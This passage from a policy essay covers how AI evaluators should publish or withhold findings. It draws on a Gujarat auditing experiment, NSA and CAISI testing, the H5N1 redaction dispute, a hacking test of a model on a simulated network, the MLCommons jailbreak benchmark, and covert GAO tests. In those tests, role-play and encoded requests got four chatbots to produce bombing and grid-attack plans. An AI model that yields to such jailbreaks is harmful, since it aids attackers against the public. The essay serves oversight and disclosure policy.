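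The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited such factories repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

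Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement was not simply due to the experiment attracting more honest firms. Factories also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

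The factory auditors in Gujarat became more honest even though their reports still went only to the factory and the regulator. This supports the case for secrecy, because it suggests that an evaluator can be honest without publishing. But someone with no stake in the result repeated some of the measurements, and the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. A classified AI programme could arrange repeat tests, but matching the regulator's power would be harder, because the American testing programme is voluntary and its executive order rules out using it to license models. An AI developer therefore has less to fear from an accurate report than a factory in Gujarat did.

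Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so their experiment cannot show whether fixed pay would have worked without the repeat measurements. They think each part needed the others. For example, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

Two people who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but a second team of AI evaluators may get a much higher score than an honest first team because it is better at eliciting the model's capabilities. The repeat test would then show that the first was too weak to rely on, even though it wouldn't prove that anyone cheated.

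Random repeats also deter cheating less when there are few tests to falsify. If a random fifth of measurements are repeated, an auditor who falsifies five of them has a 67% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8^5), while an evaluator who softens a single AI test has only a 20% chance. A programme that tests a few dozen models a year would therefore need to repeat a larger share of its tests to deter cheating equally well.

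### CAISI and the White House

Government evaluators don't need developers' money, but CAISI needs developers to hand over their models and politicians to fund it and choose its leaders. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director started in April and left within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since.

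Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre might gain influence, and perhaps a larger budget, by being closer to the president.

A small centre with no permanent director will struggle to make anyone act on its findings, and the June order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly senior officials can act when a warning reaches them. But informal reporting to those officials may leave little record. If an adviser asked an evaluator to soften a sentence about a favoured company's model, outsiders wouldn't see the original sentence or the request. This closeness would be less worrying if CAISI still routinely published its assessments, because an evaluator could then say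 that the report was due, and critics could ask why it was late.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may want competent government testers, who found serious flaws in its products in 2025. It may also prefer an agency that needs its cooperation to a regulator that could compel OpenAI to cooperate. A larger budget would help CAISI, but it would not give the centre the right to test a model or publish its findings.

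### Why officials classify too much

Officials who release a finding that helps an attacker may lose a promotion, a clearance or a job, and can go to prison if the release was unauthorised, but they rarely suffer for classifying a finding needlessly. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classification decisions went too far. President Obama's 2009 order on classification tried to correct this imbalance in penalties. It told officials not to classify information if they had significant doubt about the need, and allowed penalties for improper classification as well as for leaks. But people who would benefit from a finding can't complain about its secrecy if they don't know it exists.

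An invented example shows why a conscientious official might still choose secrecy. Suppose a warning to hospitals would prevent $10 million of damage on average, but has a 2% chance of helping somebody carry out an attack that costs $100 million. Publishing it would save $10 million and cost $2 million on average, so the public would gain $8 million. But classifying it is safer for the official's career. An official who publishes the warning has a 2% chance of being blamed for an attack, while one who classifies it has almost no chance of being blamed for the hospitals' losses, because nobody would know there had been a warning to give.

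The same official has less reason to worry whether anyone uses the finding. A classified report can count as finished work once it reaches the right office, even if nobody there can repair the software. The NSA also has an interest in keeping some flaws secret so its own hackers can use them.

Obama's order encouraged people with clearances to challenge classifications they believed were wrong. Such challenges could help if the challenger's job were to warn the public. Staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps hospitals and power companies, would have a better reason than NSA staff to object when a useful warning stayed secret, provided they could see the finding.

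Secrecy can still protect an honest government evaluator. Lobbyists cannot campaign against a finding they have not seen, and an analyst can tell a superior that a popular American model is dangerous without affecting the developer's share price. But the analyst relies on the superior to pass the warning on. Hickok objects that the executive order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government on Congress's behalf. If a superior withheld the warning, nobody outside the executive branch would be responsible for asking about it.

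### The NSA as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA acting as both author and judge of the classified tests. In commentary published by CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, Daniel Remler called it a "mystery" that CAISI was not at least a joint leader, given its experience.

One reason to give both jobs to one agency is that the people who wrote a test usually know best what a strange result means, and another agency would need time to learn. Another is that the two agencies that share the work could object to a badly chosen threshold, though they may find it hard to argue with the NSA about hacking.

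If the NSA labels a harmless model as dangerous, the developer may lose weeks of sales, while the agency gets up to 30 days with another new model. If it misses a dangerous model, it may have to explain an attack. These incentives should push the agency to label too many models. But developers can refuse to take part, and the federation points out that developers have less reason to join when they cannot see the tests or check that the NSA treats every company alike. The agency wants "access to all the models", as its deputy director said in August, so it may be more lenient with the companies it most wants to keep.

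It is hard to say which pressure will be stronger, and neither gives evaluators a reason to be accurate. Secrecy also makes it easier to move the threshold after a score comes in. An agency could raise it slightly to spare an important company or lower it to get hold of an interesting model, and in both cases the official record would show that the decision followed the rule.

### Research centres as assessors

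The federation would have government-funded research centres test models against the NSA's benchmarks. A developer would give its model directly to a centre, which would test it on secure computers, keep the full logs and code, and send a classified report to its sponsoring agency. The report would give one of three verdicts for each standard: "exceeds threshold," "undetermined," or "does not exceed threshold." The NSA's director would keep the final decision.

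The middle verdict is a good idea, because a centre that had to answer yes or no would be tempted to call a model safe after a failed attack. Another team with clearance could also check the saved logs for mistakes later.

The federation estimates that the centres would need $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. They would carry out roughly 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, which puts running costs at about $700,000 to $3.3 million per evaluation. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, or at most 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Pentagon to assign to its research centres. The federation says these are rough guesses because the Pentagon does not publish how it divides those staff-years among the centres.

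The money would be small for the Pentagon but very large for CAISI, whose budget is $10 million. The federation rejects CAISI as the assessor partly because it has too little money and staff to do the work within 30 days. That objection is weak, because the plan needs new money anyway. The federation's stronger objection is that the order assigns these decisions to national security agencies, which are unlikely to hand them over to a public-facing body.

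Time may be a greater problem than money. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, and the longest outside evaluations that Charnock and colleagues describe take more than 20. If a centre needed that long, the NSA would have to decide almost as soon as the report arrived.

The federation compares its plan with FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government checks the security of cloud computing services. Independent assessors examine each service, and government officials decide whether to accept the risk. But cloud companies generally hire and pay their own FedRAMP assessors, as the factories in Gujarat hired their auditors. The research centres would improve on that model because AI developers could neither choose nor pay them.

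But the NSA sponsors one of the four centres that the federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The centre knows the subject well, but it would check models against a test that its main customer helped to write. The Government Accountability Office has also raised concerns about such centres, including weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition, and work that spreads beyond its original purpose. The federation replies that these are problems of cost and governance and do not much affect the quality of the technical work. Weak oversight is a serious drawback, though, in a plan meant to provide a check on the NSA.

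The experiment in Gujarat suggests a cheap addition. The Pentagon could assign models to centres at random, exclude any centre that the NSA sponsors, and have a second centre repeat some of the tests without telling the first which ones. Repeating a fifth of them would add about $4–10 million a year if each repeat cost as much as the original test. The NSA's director could still overrule both centres, but it would be harder to keep that secret if the centres sent their reports to the NSA and the congressional intelligence committees at the same time. Those committees can already receive classified material.

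## Publishing part of a finding

An evaluator can often publish the part of a finding that outsiders need and withhold the part that would help an attacker. But somebody still has to get the withheld part to the people who can use it for defence. Nobody found a way to do that in the best-known attempt, which took place during a dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012.

### The H5N1 papers

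Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a form of the H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work.

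The board could only advise. The journals' editors were willing to consider cuts if the government set up a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them. Some of those officials, in countries such as Indonesia and Egypt, wanted to know the mutations so they could monitor local birds for them.

Such a system would have been hard to set up, because someone would have had to decide who in dozens of countries could receive the papers and stop those people from passing them on. Freedom of information law might have forced the US government to release details it held, while export controls could have restricted sending them abroad. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu researchers and health officials, favoured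 publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board reversed its advice at the end of March, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both came out within three months. One reason for the reversal was the missing channel, which left the board to choose between publishing everything and almost nothing. But Fouchier had also explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, contrary to many press reports, and the government had adopted a new policy for reviewing such research. The vote is therefore weak evidence about whether redaction would have worked with a proper channel.

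Publishing the redacted papers would have been a poor compromise. It would have revealed that airborne H5N1 was possible, which was itself a hazard, while withholding the mutations from the people watching for them. Redacting an AI finding can be easier, since the developer is the only important recipient of details about how to get round a model's safeguards.

### Scores from the AI Security Institute

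The UK's AI Security Institute often publishes scores with an outline of the test. In April 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just given to its Glasswing partners. The model solved 73% of the Institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. It also attacked a simulated company network, where a complete takeover required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

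The Institute did not publish the network or a record of the attacks, so outsiders could not repeat the test, but they could still judge how much the result meant. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The Institute also warned that nobody was defending the network and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the test did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

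The Institute also disclosed that Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way. Reporting only the failure would have reassured power companies about the security of their control systems, even though the model never reached the simulated one.

The Institute decides what to publish, but it needs developers' goodwill to test their models early. Readers have to trust that it chose representative tests and reported the unflattering results. The published score also does not identify any software to fix.

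### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks, has published a more detailed policy on what to withhold. Its October 2026 benchmark measures how well models resist known jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that testers gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and indiscriminate weapons. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% when the testers made the requests plainly to 18.65% when they disguised them.

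MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade and the change in its unsafe answers under attack. It publishes results for each category of harm and each type of attack only as averages across the models. Readers can therefore learn that Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked, and that attacks made the models as a group much more likely to help with weapons, but they cannot learn which model helped most with weapons. MLCommons keeps the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks private, partly so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

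MLCommons made these decisions after consulting its members and outside experts. It treated every release as irreversible and considered the worst harm that could realistically follow. It expects never to publish weapons results in more detail than the average across models. But it expects to publish results for named models on child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to abuse.

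MLCommons withholds each model's results in the other categories for reasons of accuracy. It adopted a member's suggestion to publish such results only with margins of error, which it cannot yet calculate properly. The published numbers support this caution. Eight models each answered 24 plain requests per category, giving 192 answers, so the 1.56% rate for violent crime represents three unsafe answers. For a single model, one more or one fewer unsafe answer would change the rate by over four percentage points.

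The published numbers also reveal a problem that outsiders cannot solve. MLCommons used AI systems to judge the answers and checked them against human labels. The AI judges passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark and *u* was the true share of unsafe answers, the reported share would be

0.836*u* + 0.379(1 − *u*)

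At the error rates found in the check, the judges would flag at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe, even if every answer was safe. Yet the reported share under attack was 18.65%, so the judges must have raised false alarms less often in the benchmark than in the check. The human-labelled answers may have been unusually hard to judge. Maple and colleagues warn that the errors may vary between models and attacks, and that nobody should treat the reported rates as precise. But readers cannot correct the rates without the individual answers.

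MLCommons reserves those answers for auditors and researchers it authorises. So far a member organisation has reviewed how the attacks were implemented. An unaffiliated reviewer with access to the judges' decisions could settle the question about error rates and publish the result without revealing any prompts.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get two of the chatbots, chosen at random, to help plan a bombing and the other two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted at first, but the investigators got a plan from each in less than 12 hours. GAO released its report on 18 November.

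GAO itself chose to withhold the prompts, some details of the plans, and which chatbot produced which plan. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) notes that the report did name general kinds of jailbreak, such as role-playing and putting requests in code. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh described a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work and thought silence would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

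The report described the method in enough detail for developers to criticise it. GAO ran only four tests, one for each chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Anthropic objected that this was too few for statistical significance and that nobody could use the results to compare the chatbots. MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO agreed on both points. If every test had the same chance of success, four successes out of four would rule out only success rates below about 47%, at 95% confidence. For any one chatbot, a single success would rule out only rates below 5%.

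The small number of tests barely weakens GAO's main finding, because one success is enough to show that someone can get round a safeguard. Anthropic's more serious objection is that GAO had no comparison group using only ordinary internet searches, so it could not say how much the chatbots added. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. The tests therefore support repairing the safeguards, but they do not show how much more likely an attack has become.

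Other disputes depend on material that GAO withheld. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what investigators added from their own research. OpenAI also said that it considered three of 325 responses to be breaches of its policies. It said that it had given the requests behind all 325 to its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which refused the ones that had led to those three. No independent tester checked this. Without the transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether three was a fair count or whether ChatGPT supplied the most dangerous parts of the plan.

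Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked GAO for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. This is the same problem as with H5N1, but it is much easier to solve because GAO could send each developer the full record of its own chatbot's test. OpenAI's experiment suggests that it already had the requests GAO sent to its chatbot, either from GAO or from its own logs.

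### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators now work in a developer's offices with access to its systems, staff and documents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to attack the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since promised to host such evaluators permanently, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised similar access.

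People with this much access will see trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses, so they need to agree with the developer in advance on what they may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of public disclosure. At every level, the developer gets the full findings in private.

| Level | What the public learns | What an outsider can check |
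|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | Nothing |
| Statement | Which company, the purpose and the dates | That a review took place |
| Summary report | Main findings, scope, access, limitations and recommendations | Whether the evaluators could examine the right things |
| Detailed report | Methods, evidence and unresolved questions as well | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions |

Publishing a statement can be worse than publishing nothing if people take the review itself as proof that the company is safe. A developer might also press evaluators to leave a near miss out of a summary because nobody was hurt, even though it exposed a serious flaw. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months.

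They would let the developer correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but not remove findings just because they are unfavourable. The evaluators would decide the final text and state whether any cut affected their conclusions. Amodei has proposed similar limits, under which a company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to somebody else.

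A company could call many things "commercially sensitive". It might claim that competitors would benefit from knowing what share of its agents' activity goes unmonitored, even though that could be the most important number in the report. The evaluators' statement about cuts is the best protection against this. If they wrote that a missing number was essential to their conclusion, readers would at least know to be suspicious and could ask the company for the number.

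METR and Redwood worked under looser terms at OpenAI. The company could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. The report still explained the significance of the cuts. In a wider report on several developers, METR acknowledged removing some supporting context without marking each omission. The evaluators' candour helped readers of both reports, but future evaluators may be less candid unless their contracts protect them.

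Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that the review took place. This could persuade nervous companies to take part. Blocking a report would still reflect badly on a developer if companies usually published favourable ones, because readers would reasonably assume that the blocked report was bad. But they would not know whether it described a minor embarrassment or a serious danger.

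If the developer ignored the withheld findings, the evaluators could take them to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government body in a largely unredacted report. Developers have not agreed to this last step as a general rule, and requiring it may make them less willing to give evaluators access.

### More secrecy as the danger grows

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose making information more secret as a model gets closer to a dangerous capability. Developers would agree on "red lines", levels of risk unacceptable without adequate safeguards, and on the lesser abilities that lead up to each one. In hacking, for example, a model might learn to find a flaw, then exploit it, and later take over a whole network unaided. Each ability would fall into a zone according to its distance from the red line.

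Under Pistillo and Stix's proposal, a developer would report each new ability to a government AI safety institute as soon as its own tests detected it, before releasing the model. The institute would guard the information more strictly in each successive zone, classifying it if necessary, and could share it with foreign institutes that could protect it equally well. Pistillo and Stix wanted earlier reports because developers often disclosed capabilities only when they released a model, or later. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card until August.

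Anthropic already had a simple version of graded access in 2024. Its policy was to give most staff a redacted summary of a model's capability report and to give a smaller group a nearly complete version. It would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's existing standard, and it would publish a summary when it released the model.

It makes sense to share more information in early warnings, since an ability far from the red line gives attackers little help. The scheme is less convincing close to the line, where it would treat the ability to break into hospital software the same as the ability to design an untreatable virus. If an institute classified everything about the hospital software finding, it would exclude the software's makers just when they had the most work to do. The grade should therefore also depend on who can fix the problem.

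Graded secrecy can also reveal the result it is meant to hide. If an institute published routine results for a developer's first four models and nothing for the fifth, people would guess that the fifth had reached a higher zone. The institute could avoid this by publishing the same short statement for every model, but the statement would have to be too vague to reveal the zone. Pistillo and Stix concentrate on sharing with governments and do not address public disclosure.

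### Whether a score tells attackers which model to use

A published score can help attackers even without a recipe, because they can pick the model that scores highest. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could point attackers to weak systems and effective kinds of attack. They think this matters especially for open-weight models, because nobody can repair copies people have already downloaded.

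How much a published ranking helps an attacker depends on how many chatbots they can try. In an invented example, an attacker can choose among four chatbots, which have a 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% chance of giving useful help on one attempt. An attacker who tries one at random has a 24% chance of success, and a published ranking raises that to 60%. But an attacker who tries each chatbot once has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once, even without the ranking.

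A ranking of chatbots mostly saves hackers time, because they can see whether they got into the target. In biology, a novice may be unable to tell a working protocol from a plausible wrong one, and so may be unable to choose between the answers from four chatbots. A ranking based on experts' marks would supply the judgement the novice lacks. This is a good reason for MLCommons to be stricter about weapons than about most other categories.

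The danger also depends on whether attackers can get the model. When the AI Security Institute published its Mythos Preview results, ordinary users had no access to the model, so the score could not have led them to start using it. The score may have made the model more attractive to thieves, but Anthropic had already announced the model's hacking abilities. The same score would be more useful to attackers if anyone could download the model, though they could also measure its hacking skill themselves.

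Leaving out the names, as GAO did, removes the ranking, but customers then cannot avoid the weakest product, and each company can assure them that its own has since improved. These drawbacks were small in GAO's case because all four chatbots failed, and one test of each could not support a ranking anyway. If a larger study found one chatbot much weaker than the others, GAO could name it after a delay, as in coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

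### Whether a summary misleads

A short summary is easy to misread when its basis is hidden. Until Fouchier explained the data, many people believed that his airborne virus killed ferrets. GAO described the chatbots' plans as "largely viable", but the experts and site visits also revealed that the plans to attack the grid used inaccurate maps and overlooked walls. Someone who read only that four chatbots had planned terrorist attacks would not know about these errors, or that GAO had not compared the chatbots with an internet search.

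A favourable grade can also mislead. Three of the large models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. They may have recognised the disguise and refused, failed to understand the request, or answered in a form that the AI judges failed to decode. Maple and colleagues cannot yet say which. This matters because a model that is safe only because it does not understand a request could become unsafe when its developer improves it.

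Evaluators can prevent many of these misreadings without helping attackers. They can publish the number of attempts, the comparison group, the errors they found, and whether the safeguards were on. They can also say how long they tested the model and how much access they had to it. An attacker learns little from knowing that a team spent three weeks on a test or ran it ten times.

These details matter most for an all-clear, because that result depends heavily on elicitation. Publishing the hours, tools and general methods would let readers rule out a careless test, but not tell them whether the team had missed a prompt that would have worked. Someone outside the team would still need to read the private record and try other approaches.
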